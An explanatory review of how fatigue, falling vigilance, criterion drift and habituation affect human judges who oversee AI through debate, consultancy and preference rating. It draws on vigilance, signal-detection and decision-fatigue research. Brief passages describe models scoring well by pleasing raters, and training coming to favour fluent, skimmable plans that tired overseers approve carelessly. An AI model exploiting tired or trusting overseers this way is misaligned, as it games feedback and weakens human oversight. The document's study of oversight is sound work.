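# Fatigue, falling vigilance and drift in human judges during long AI oversight sessions

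## What changes in a judge over a long session?

Human oversight of AI often depends on a judge, a person who decides which AI answer or argument is right, usually without being able to check it fully. Judges take part in AI safety experiments and supply ratings that developers use to train their models. The work is mostly careful reading, which a judge may do for several hours in a day or return to over many weeks. Over that time, the judge may grow tired or careless, apply a different standard, or begin to take the AI's word for things. The judge may also get better at the job, and an observer may find it hard to tell these changes apart.

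### Why people judge systems that know more than they do

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People say which of several responses to a prompt they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict those preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). Human preferences also depend on a response's length, its persuasiveness and whether it agrees with the rater's own views, so a model can score well by pleasing the rater without being right.

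The difficulty grows when the model is more capable than the person rating it. In its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a judge who may have to rate code without being able to tell, just from reading it, whether it will run. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such models scalable oversight. Most proposals are oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures a judge follows to evaluate an AI.

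Debate and consultancy are common oversight protocols. In a debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, assuming that it is easier to refute a lie than to lie successfully. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, in which one unreliable expert addresses one person who cannot check the expert's claims.

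To test whether a protocol works, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Liu and colleagues used detective stories with a known culprit. In both cases the researchers could count how often judges were right, which nobody could do with an open scientific question.

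### An afternoon of twelve debates

Consider an invented judge, Joan, who has twelve debates to get through in one session, meaning a stretch of judging between two long rests. Each takes about fifteen minutes. She starts at one o'clock, takes a twenty-minute break after the sixth debate and finishes at twenty past four. The debaters are AI models, and otherwise she works under the rules that Michael and colleagues used. After each round she states how probable she finds each answer, then either ends the debate or asks for another round. Her score is

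log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. The researchers pay her by the hour whatever she scores, but they rank the judges on a leaderboard.

Joan's attention may decline first. At one o'clock she compares every quotation with the claim it is meant to support, but by a quarter past two she misses a quotation that does not support its claim at all. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. People miss more infrequent signals as their time on task (the minutes worked, or items judged, since the last break) increases. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, in which people watched or listened for occasional signals and missed more of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback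 on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

The comparison fits Joan only loosely, because she knows that one side in every debate is arguing for a wrong answer. It better fits the auditor AISI describes, who checks a stream of AI activity that is nearly all fine and must catch the rare failure.

A judge may also become less willing to make an effort. In the ninth debate Joan leans towards the correct answer at 70% and could ask for another round. If that round raised her confidence to 90%, her score would improve by about 0.36, seven times the 0.05 deducted for the round. She ends the debate anyway because she does not feel like reading more. This is a likely sign of mental fatigue, which is tiredness from sustained mental work, felt as reluctance to make further effort. Goodman, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches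 to inducing mental fatigue*, describe it similarly, as lethargy, tiredness and an aversion to continuing the task, but they warn that no agreed scientific definition exists. They also note that poorer performance may reflect a shift in motivation. Joan might skip the round because she is bored, or because she no longer cares about her place on the leaderboard.

Her standard can move as well. Early on she treats a selectively trimmed quotation as a serious flaw. Two hours later she reports a flaw only when a debater has plainly misstated the story. A gradual change in the standard a judge applies is drift, and it can happen with or without tiredness. Drift and failing attention both show up as missed flaws, and researchers separate them with two quantities from signal detection theory, the statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a judge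 tells sound cases from flawed ones. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence the judge requires before reporting a flaw. If H is the share of flawed arguments that Joan reports and F the share of sound arguments that she wrongly reports, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose that, over many such afternoons, Joan reports 80% of flawed arguments and 20% of sound ones in her first hour, which gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of zero. In her last hour she reports only 60% of the flawed ones. If her false reports have dropped to 8%, d′ is still about 1.7 and c has risen to roughly 0.6, so she can tell good arguments from bad as well as before but is harder to convince that something is wrong. If her false reports have instead risen to 40%, c is still zero and d′ has fallen to 0.5, so she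 has become worse at telling them apart. Researchers disagree about which of these changes usually causes the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the field, cites work that attributes much of the decline to a stricter criterion, driven by motivation and effort.

Joan's debaters also summarise the evidence at the end of each round. She checks the first few summaries against the quotations and finds them accurate. By the tenth debate she has stopped checking. This is habituation, in which a response weakens with repeated exposure. Here, Joan scrutinises AI output less. As long as the summaries are accurate, skipping the checks saves time and does no harm. If she accepts a wrong summary when a check would have shown the error, habituation has led to over-reliance. The risk is greater in a consultancy than in a debate, because no opponent is there to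 object. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. That finding compares advisers of different strength, so it does not show that a judge grows more trusting over a long session.

Meanwhile Joan may be learning, meaning that practice or feedback is lastingly improving her skill. She sees the correct answer after every debate, a rule Michael and colleagues chose so that judges could adjust their strategy after mistakes. By the twelfth debate she may have noticed that a debater who dodges a direct question is often hiding a passage. The feedback might also help sustain her attention, as it did for Mackworth's watchers. Michael and colleagues point out that a debate system in real use may not be able to offer such feedback, so judges in an experiment that provides it could improve or hold steady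 when judges without it would not.

### Minutes, hours and weeks

These changes depend on different spans of time, the shortest of which is the time since the judge's last break. Joan has been on task for ninety minutes when she takes a break at half past two, and the count restarts from zero when she returns at ten to three. If her missed quotations are a vigilance decrement, she should catch more of them in the seventh debate, after the break, than in the sixth.

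The next clock counts hours worked that day, and the break does not reset it. At ten to three Joan has done an hour and a half of judging, on top of whatever she did that morning, and some of her reluctance may last until she sleeps. Hours worked also tend to rise with the time of day. A judge who always starts at one o'clock will always do her twelfth debate in the late afternoon, so a researcher who sees her performance dip at four cannot tell whether the work or the time of day caused it.

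Judges can also change over weeks or months. Michael and colleagues collected their debates between February and August 2023 from a group of 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Over that long, learning, drift and habituation can all build up, because a night's rest does not erase a skill or a habit. Klein and Feltmate recount an exchange at a 1961 symposium on vigilance, where one participant reported that practice from one day to the next had produced more correct detections and fewer false ones, which means d′ had increased. People can therefore get worse during each watch but better from one watch to the next, and an average over the whole period would hide both changes.

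Many experiments cannot measure how judges change over a long session because each person judges only one case. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge one debate each, after a short practice round, in a task designed to last about fifteen minutes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments, one per participant, so that one debate could not influence the next. This design is sensible for comparing protocols, but it means that every judge in the data is a newcomer at the very start of a session.

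### Why faster judgments are hard to read

If Joan takes eighteen minutes over her first debate and nine over her last, she may have learned to go straight to the parts of a transcript that decide the matter, or she may equally have stopped reading the second half. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, as a possible sign of waning attention. This is a reasonable sign to watch for, but a judge who had become quicker at reaching the same verdicts would show the same pattern.

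Slower judgments are also hard to interpret. Goodman and colleagues list slowed responses among the signs of mental fatigue, but most of the laboratory tasks behind that observation require an answer to each item as it appears. Joan can end a debate whenever she likes. Fatigue could make her read more slowly but also give up sooner, and the effects on her total time would partly cancel out.

Rising agreement with the AI is also ambiguous. If Joan disputes fewer of the debaters' summaries in week three than in week one, the summaries may have improved or she may have stopped checking them. Even steady accuracy doesn't show that she is trying as hard as before, because growing skill can make up for falling effort. Timing alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a researcher also needs to know whether Joan's judgments were right and whether she still notices flaws.

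### What depends on it

Changes in a judge over a session can distort a study's results. Suppose Joan had judged six debates before the break and six consultancies after it. If she did worse on the consultancies, the cause might be the protocol or the time of day, and her verdicts alone wouldn't show which. A protocol that demands more reading may also tire judges sooner, in which case tiredness is one of the protocol's drawbacks and researchers should want to measure it. Studies with one debate per person avoid confusing the effects of protocol and time, but they may overstate how well a protocol will work when people later use it in long shifts.

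Fatigue could also affect training. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe how a tired overseer may approve an AI's plan quickly because the rationale reads fluently. If developers count that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careless approval more likely. They propose this as a possible mechanism and do not present an experiment that demonstrates it. The first step, in which careless approvals shape training, requires little beyond ordinary training on human feedback, since a reward model cannot distinguish which preferences came from a judge who had stopped reading. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and throughput (the amount that people can review) among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and they consider the cognitive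 side of these judgements badly under-examined.

Much of the available evidence therefore comes from other kinds of work: watching for signals, making long runs of decisions, labelling data, marking exams and using automated aids. These tasks can be very different from Joan's. Of the 72 studies that Goodman and colleagues reviewed, 38 tired people out with a version of the Stroop task, in which participants typically name the colour of a printed word while ignoring its meaning. Mackworth's participants watched a display for brief signals. Neither group had to follow an argument, weigh two accounts of a story or decide when they had read enough. These studies can help identify which changes to look for in a judge of AI arguments, but they are a poor guide to how large those changes will be or how soon they will begin.

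## Why does attention fall on long watching tasks?

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. Much of what psychologists know about sustained attention still comes from tasks like the one he devised.

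### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simple clock. Its pointer moved round a plain white face in regular jumps, and participants had to report any double jump. According to PsyToolkit, an online collection of psychology experiments, double jumps made up just over half a percent of the pointer's movements. The longest sessions lasted two hours.

Detection accuracy fell by about 10% over the first half hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on monitoring by tank crews and similar teams. The chapter also cites later work in which the whole decline took 20 to 35 minutes, at least half of it in the first 15. On especially demanding displays, people began to miss more signals within a few minutes.

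If Joan followed the same curve during her afternoon of debates, most of her decline would be over before her third debate. A researcher who compared her first hour with her third would underestimate the decline, because most of it would happen during the first hour and lower that hour's average.

### Which tasks produce a steeper decline

Psychologists call anything the watcher has to inspect an event, whether or not it turns out to be a signal. When events come faster, people detect fewer signals and their performance tends to fall more steeply, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Irregular timing also lowers performance, because people can no longer rest between events. People also perform worse when signals are faint or brief, or when they don't know when or where the next one will appear.

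People also detect more signals if they trained with frequent signals rather than rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the later test.

The role of memory load is more disputed. Some tasks show everything needed for the decision on the screen, such as two lines to compare, while others require the watcher to compare each event with a remembered standard. According to Klein and Feltmate, Raja Parasuraman concluded in the late 1970s that sensitivity fell only when events came fast and the watcher had to rely on a remembered standard.

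Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, suspected that time pressure explained the difference. They had 57 students watch pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes, with a new pair every two seconds. Accuracy fell faster in the group that relied on memory only when the researchers counted slow responses as errors. When they did not, accuracy fell at similar rates in both groups. Memory load seems to have slowed people's responses more than it reduced their accuracy.

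In a smaller experiment, *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026) tested 30 people on both kinds of task and also found that they did no worse on the one that depended on memory. Accuracy fell from 91% in the first quarter to 89% afterwards. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people raised more false alarms in the task that did not depend on memory.

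Experiments with complicated displays have produced contradictory results. In an early one, people monitored three displays at once, and their performance fell from the first signal onward. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout, so the lack of decline does not necessarily mean they performed well.

### Four explanations

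The dominant explanation has long been resource depletion, the idea that sustained attention draws on a limited mental supply and that continuous watching uses it up faster than the watcher can restore it. If this is right, people should become less sensitive to signals over time, and sooner when the task is harder or faster.

Underload theories instead attribute the decline to the dullness of tasks such as watching a clock. On this view, arousal falls, responses become automatic and the mind wanders. If so, people should think about other things more as their attention declines, and a more interesting task should reduce the decline.

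Resource-control theory combines parts of both. Its proponents hold that a person's total attention stays constant, but that the mind wanders by default unless executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and resist distraction, prevents it. They argue that as this control weakens, attention shifts from the task to mind-wandering. The theory therefore predicts that control and detection should decline together, and that people whose control doesn't weaken should keep detecting signals.

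The opportunity-cost account holds that people keep weighing the task against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about, and withdraw effort as the alternatives come to seem more worthwhile. On this view, no mental resource has run out, so raising the value of the task should restore performance without rest. People doing two tasks at once may improve at one while getting worse at the other.

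### How the explanations have fared

Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested the resource-control prediction with data from 589 people who worked for nearly 33 minutes without a break. On most trials, participants reported which way a central arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows beside it. The researchers measured executive control by how much conflicting arrows slowed responses and increased errors. On other trials, participants had to notice that the central arrow had moved slightly up or down.

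Control and detection both declined, and detection fell more steeply in people whose control got worse. But the correlation between the two declines was only −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. People whose control did not weaken still missed more signals as time went on. The measure of change in control was unreliable, which would make any true relationship look weaker. Even so, these results suggest that loss of control is a minor cause of the decline in detection, whereas in the theory it is the main one.

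Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tried to separate three of the explanations. Across two experiments, 123 people spent about twelve minutes doing a driving-like tracking task while responding to targets. If depletion causes the decline, it should be clearest when targets come quickly. If underload causes it, it should be clearest when they come slowly. If opportunity cost causes it, performance on the two tasks should diverge. The timing of the decline differed between measures, and Rann and Almor concluded that all three explanations had some support. That conclusion is plausible, but it does little to help choose between them.

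Studies that change people's motivation are more informative. The editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, September 2026) describes two in which greater motivation or interest reduced both the decline in performance and the growth in mind-wandering or media use. Luna and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an unexpected cash reward improved performance after an hour. A reward should not help someone whose mental resources are fully depleted, so these findings count against the simplest version of the depletion explanation. However, the recovery was only partial, and Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single explanation is sufficient.

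### Poorer detection or a stricter standard?

The explanations also differ on what gets worse. Depletion implies that watchers lose the ability to tell signals from non-signals, but they might instead keep that ability and demand more evidence before reporting a signal. The two measures already applied to Joan separate these possibilities. The ability to tell signals from non-signals is measured by d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), and the amount of evidence demanded is measured by c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

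A judge might start the day by reporting 80% of flawed answers (hits) and 20% of sound ones (false alarms). The z values are 0.84 and −0.84, so d′ (sensitivity) is 1.68 and c (the criterion for reporting a flaw) is 0. Later she reports only 65% of the flawed answers. If her false alarms have fallen to 10%, d′ is 1.67 and c has risen to 0.45, so she has become stricter about what she reports but can still tell flawed answers from sound ones about as well as before.

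If her false-alarm rate has stayed at 20%, d′ has dropped to 1.23 and c has risen to 0.23, because she is reporting fewer flaws overall.

One reason a criterion might rise is that people expect too many signals at first and then learn how rare they are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this idea. On this account, some of the vigilance decrement is a sensible adjustment to the task that would happen even without tiredness.

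In practice, a stricter criterion is hard to tell from lost sensitivity, because many watchers raise hardly any false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that if false alarms start near zero they have no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity. Suppose a watcher inspects 100 non-signals in each half of a watch and raises one false alarm in each half, while hits fall from 80% to 63%. Calculated sensitivity (d′) drops from about 3.2 to 2.7. But a watcher whose true chance of a false alarm had fallen from 1.5% to 0.4% could easily produce the same counts, and their true d′ would have stayed at about 3.0.

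People also have lapses, during which they stop processing the display altogether and either do nothing or guess. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that two numbers, the hit rate and the false alarm rate, are too few to determine sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses. Some researchers therefore vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses and guesses change its top and bottom, because an inattentive person will miss even an obvious signal.

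### The dispute over sensitivity

Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decline since at least 1963. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion (people need more evidence before they report a signal), while J. Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to lost sensitivity (people get worse at telling signals from noise). A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies appeared to favour lost sensitivity. Sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, and it fell in most kinds of task.

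In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this evidence was an artefact of rare false alarms. They asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group they included the names of other creatures as tempting wrong answers, to produce more false alarms. When they analysed only the targets and these words, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell. Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed their theory and methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and his colleagues ignored large parts of the literature.

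Later studies of the S-shaped curves have given more support to the criterion as an explanation. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), McCarley and Yamani found that 99 young adults showed a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses as the task went on. A reanalysis of data from 553 people, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, pointed to changes in the criterion and lapse rate as the general causes.

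In 2026, McCarley and colleagues published the largest test of sensitivity under heavy demands, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*. To encourage a loss of sensitivity, they had 356 people judge the distance between two small marks in flickering visual noise, at a forced pace of 40 trials a minute. They found decisive evidence that people adopted a stricter criterion and lapsed more often, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalysed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a poorly specified statistical model.

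*Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a different task. People classified every image in a stream as short or long, so a failure to respond could not be mistaken for a judgement of "short". The criterion rose by about 0.07 with each five-minute block, while sensitivity (d′) showed no reliable change. People also failed to respond more often as time went on, but this did not drive the change in criterion.

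Some results still suggest that sensitivity itself falls. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people who worked for 18 minutes without feedback had a large fall in d′, slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes. With feedback, the fall was well under half that size. J. Mackworth and Taylor had also reported falling sensitivity when people had to choose between alternatives, a format in which reluctance to report a signal should not matter.

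Lapses could explain part of both results, since inattentive people guess, and guessing lowers the measured d′. Shortly before the 2026 experiments, Klein and Feltmate thought it unjustified to rule out sensitivity loss in every vigilance task. That still seems right, but given the newer evidence, a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses are more likely causes of the decline in most tasks.

### From watching clocks to judging arguments

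A debate differs from Mackworth's clock in almost every feature that steepens the decline. The clock kept moving whether or not anyone was looking. Joan works at her own pace with the transcript in front of her, so if her mind wanders for ten seconds, she can reread the paragraph. The letter experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues suggests that this matters, because the extra disadvantage of relying on memory disappeared once slow answers counted as correct. Joan's lapses may therefore lengthen her reading time without changing her verdicts, if she notices them and bothers to go back.

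Debates are also more varied. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* distinguishes vigilance, like driving on an empty motorway, from more intense sustained attention, like driving through a city at rush hour. Judging a debate is closer to city driving, and the rival explanations make different predictions about it. If attention is a supply that runs out, close reading should exhaust Joan sooner than watching a clock would. If boredom is the cause, a fresh story every fifteen minutes should keep her attention from falling. On the opportunity-cost account, her attention depends partly on what else she could be doing, so a phone on the desk might matter more than the difficulty of the text.

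Laboratory tasks that depend on thinking more than on eyesight give mixed results. In one set of experiments with pairs of digits, people detected fewer signals over time when the rule defining a signal was simple, but more when it was complicated. Other researchers could not reproduce the improvement.

In a more carefully controlled test, Gyles and colleagues asked 180 people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers and showed them four three-digit numbers at a time. Participants had 1.5 seconds to decide whether the numbers together indicated malicious activity. The correct answer was yes on 20% of trials.

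Over twelve minutes the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point, too small a change to distinguish from none. The estimated share of trials lost to lapses rose from 5% to 7%, and people became less inclined to guess that there was an attack, but they also became more accurate at averaging the numbers, which partly offset these changes. The task is closer to Joan's work than watching a clock is, because it requires weighing several pieces of evidence. But it is fast and repetitive, and it lasted less time than one of her debates, so it offers little guidance on her third hour.

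The share of flawed cases also differs. Judges in debates, or in consultancies where the adviser is wrong half the time, have no reason to conclude that flaws are rare. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, signals made up between 2% and 36% of trials, and the criterion rose more over time when signals were rarer. But more frequent signals do not eliminate the decline. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched for targets that made up 10, 15 or 20% of images, and their detection rate still fell.

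The effect of a stricter criterion for finding fault also depends on the form of the verdict. In a consultancy, it leads the judge to accept more wrong answers. In a debate, the judge still has to pick a side, and a stricter criterion need not favour the wrong one. Lapses in attention are a danger in both protocols, because a judge who has not taken in the argument can only guess.

Flaws may be much rarer when a judge audits a deployed AI system, and a stricter criterion can then reduce total errors while letting more flaws through. Suppose Joan checks 1,000 AI answers, of which 10 are flawed, and her criterion rises as in the worked example, from 80% hits and 20% false alarms to 65% and 10%. Her total errors fall from 200 to about 103 because she wrongly flags far fewer sound answers, but the number of flawed answers she misses rises from 2 to between 3 and 4. If half of the 1,000 answers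 were flawed, as in a typical experiment, the same change would increase her errors from 200 to 225. Her stricter criterion would therefore lower her measured accuracy in an experiment with balanced cases but raise it in deployment, even though she would miss more flaws there.

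## Do many hard decisions in a row make judgement worse?

Joan's work involves more choosing than watching, and a long run of choices may cause a separate problem, which psychologists call decision fatigue. The idea is that deciding takes mental effort, so people decide differently, and usually worse, after doing a lot of it. They supposedly fall back on whatever is easiest, such as leaving things as they are, playing safe or giving their usual answer. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings.

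### The parole boards

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings that eight parole judges made over 50 days on prisoners' requests, most of them for release and the rest for a change in terms. The judges had more than 20 years' experience on average. They heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with two meal breaks that split the day into three sessions. The share of requests they granted fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost zero by the end, and recovered after each meal.

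Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired parole judges chose the easier ruling, which was to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusals did seem to take less work, since they averaged 5.2 minutes against 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written decisions were about half as long. All eight parole judges ruled favourably more often early in a session than late in one. Board members seem not to have noticed this pattern, since 15 of 16 said in a survey that the order of cases made no difference.

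The graph falls to zero partly because of how the researchers drew it. Sessions varied from 2 cases to 28, so the last points are based on few rulings. The graph covers the first 95% of cases in each session. If it covered only the first 80%, the drop would be about 45 percentage points instead of 65.

### Was it tiredness or timetabling?

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied within months that the order of cases was not random. Lawyers, a parole judge and prison and court staff had told them that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their own data, unrepresented prisoners succeeded 15% of the time and represented prisoners 35%. The order of cases could therefore explain some of the decline but probably not all of it, because even a session that began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented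 ones would show a drop of just 20 points. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they allowed for legal representation, though they did not report whether it stayed as large.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, proposed a less obvious explanation. He simulated a perfectly consistent parole judge who never tires, hears cases in random order and has a rough time limit for each session. If the next case looks too long to finish in time, she takes her break and hears it afterwards. Favourable rulings take longer, so she postpones them more often. With five minutes left, 46% of unfavourable rulings would still fit, but only 12% of favourable ones. About 36% of all requests succeed, but by these figures only about 13% of those that fit would. The postponed case then opens the next session and raises the success rate there. The simulated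 rulings showed a decline much like the real one.

The explanation works only if judges can roughly guess how long a case will take. Danziger and colleagues said parole judges knew nothing about a case until the prisoner appeared, while Glöckner thought rough cues, such as the amount of paperwork, would be enough. When he assumed the judges had no foresight, the decline disappeared. It came back only when he also dropped the last 5% of cases, as Danziger and colleagues had done, and let each ruling resemble the one before.

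He also thought the effect was too big to be plausible. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations (a different quantity from the d′ that measures sensitivity), and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. A fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to a d of 1.96.

Two of the original researchers have since analysed new data from the parole boards. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) covers 804 rulings and reports a smaller decline, from about 60% to about 30%. Later prisoners were again less likely to have a lawyer, but the other 11 characteristics the researchers checked did not vary reliably with position. The decline persisted when they held legal representation constant, and their tests gave little support to Glöckner's timetabling explanation as the main cause.

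The researchers also had evidence on whether the later rulings were worse, which most research on decision fatigue lacks. Prisoners who appeared later were more likely to return to prison, by about one percentage point for each place in the queue. If the order was close to random, the extra refusals did harm and did not just reflect caution. An order effect therefore looks likely, though much smaller than the famous graph suggests. We cannot tell from the data whether fatigue, hunger or mood caused it.

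### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues tentatively attributed the pattern to mental depletion. They drew on the theory of ego depletion, introduced in 1998, which treats self-control as a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. To test this, experimenters typically gave one group a demanding first task and another group an easy version, then compared both groups on a second task.

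Large replications have found almost no ego-depletion effect. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016), 23 laboratories tested about 2,140 people and found an effect of d = 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero. Critics objected that the tasks were unusual for the field, so for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues asked specialists in the theory to propose tasks. Some participants crossed out every letter "e" in a text, under instructions that varied in difficulty, and then tried to solve impossible puzzles. Others wrote a story, with or without awkward restrictions, and then answered estimation questions.

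Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, the effect size (d) was 0.06. The data were four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of around 0.3, the size the researchers had specified for comparison. They had excluded 30% of participants under rules set in advance. With everyone included, d rose to 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny.

A short laboratory task is a poor substitute for a day of hearings, so these results do not rule out fatigue at work. But they remove the main theoretical reason to expect a large effect after a few hours of decisions. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) describes how researchers have moved away from explaining fatigue as a drained resource and towards explaining it as changes in motivation and attention.

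### Tiredness as a higher price for information

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) used a theory of this newer kind, called rational inattention, in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. The theory comes from economics and partly resembles the opportunity-cost account of vigilance. Information improves a decision but takes effort to gather, so a sensible person weighs the expected benefit against the effort. In the model, tiredness increases that effort, so the person plans to gather less information and relies more on what she already believed.

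In the standard version, the probability of choosing option i in a particular case is

P(i) = pᵢ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ),

where pᵢ is how often the person chooses that option across all cases, vᵢ is what it would be worth in this case and λ is the cost of information. When λ is small, the details of the case dominate. As λ grows, the exponential terms all approach 1 and her choice depends more and more on habit. The habit itself (pᵢ) also shifts towards whichever option was likelier to be right at the outset.

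Suppose Joan is judging consultancies, knows that 70% of the answers are sound and gets one point for each correct verdict. If λ is 0.46, her best strategy is to accept 96% of the sound answers and 25% of the flawed ones. If tiredness raises λ to 0.72, she still accepts 95% of the sound answers, but also 56% of the flawed ones. In signal detection terms, this rise lowers her sensitivity and makes her criterion for reporting a flaw stricter. If λ goes above about 1.2, reading is no longer worth the effort and she accepts every answer.

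### The Swedish triage nurses

Andersson and colleagues tested this account on nurses at 1177 Direct, a Swedish telephone service that advises callers on how urgently they need care. The nurses rate each call on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". A typical shift lasts six to eight hours, with half an hour for lunch and one or two shorter breaks. The nurses take about 21 calls per shift, most under ten minutes.

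The service suits the question because calls reach the available nurses in a nearly random order, so nurses don't save the easy patients for the end of a shift. The researchers explored about 203,000 earlier judgements to find fair comparisons, then wrote down their hypotheses, exclusion rules and planned analysis. The journal accepted this plan before the researchers had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses in the autumns of 2021 and 2022.

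They made two comparisons. The first used 9,648 calls from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap, so tired and fresh nurses take calls from the same pool of patients at the same time of day. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, compared with about 35 minutes and four calls for the afternoon nurses. The second used nearly 5,000 calls from busy periods, in which a nurse took at least five calls in quick succession, paused for 8 to 40 minutes and took at least five more.

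The first hypothesis was that tired nurses would fall back on their personal default, the rating they most often gave to that type of call. The second was that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, because sending a patient to be seen is safer than waiting and avoids further questions.

The results supported neither hypothesis. On the overlapping shifts, the odds of a default rating were 7% higher for the tired nurses, with a 95% interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. Their urgency ratings were also slightly higher (d = 0.05). Nurses gave slightly fewer default ratings and slightly lower urgency ratings before a break than after it, the opposite of what the hypotheses predicted. Call length changed very little, and nurses consulted colleagues or outside experts about equally often whether tired or fresh.

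The researchers summarised each result with a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. All four favoured no effect, by factors of between 22 and 67. The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest, because a Bayes factor depends on which effects the rival hypothesis allows. Here, the possible effects were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 10, although urgency ratings run only from 0 to 4. Data that show a small effect or none will always count heavily against a hypothesis that allows such large effects. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the urgency result on the overlapping shifts would not have clearly favoured either hypothesis.

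The intervals are better evidence. For urgency on the overlapping shifts, the upper end of the interval is a d of about 0.10, half the effect the study was designed to detect. This is consistent with a small rise in urgency but rules out a change as large as those in the parole findings.

A researcher could easily have reached the opposite conclusion from the same records. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and to 19.3% at around six in the evening. Andersson and colleagues think this is probably because different patients call later in the day, for example after local clinics have closed.

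### Positive findings in medicine and finance

Many studies have reported decision fatigue. Choudhury and Saravanan reviewed 23, 13 of them from healthcare. In one study, Allan and colleagues found that 150 nurses on a medical helpline became more cautious as the time since their last break increased. This contradicts the Swedish result most directly, because both studies looked at helpline nurses. Emil Persson, who also worked on the Swedish project, found that the share of patients orthopaedic surgeons put forward for an operation fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day shift.

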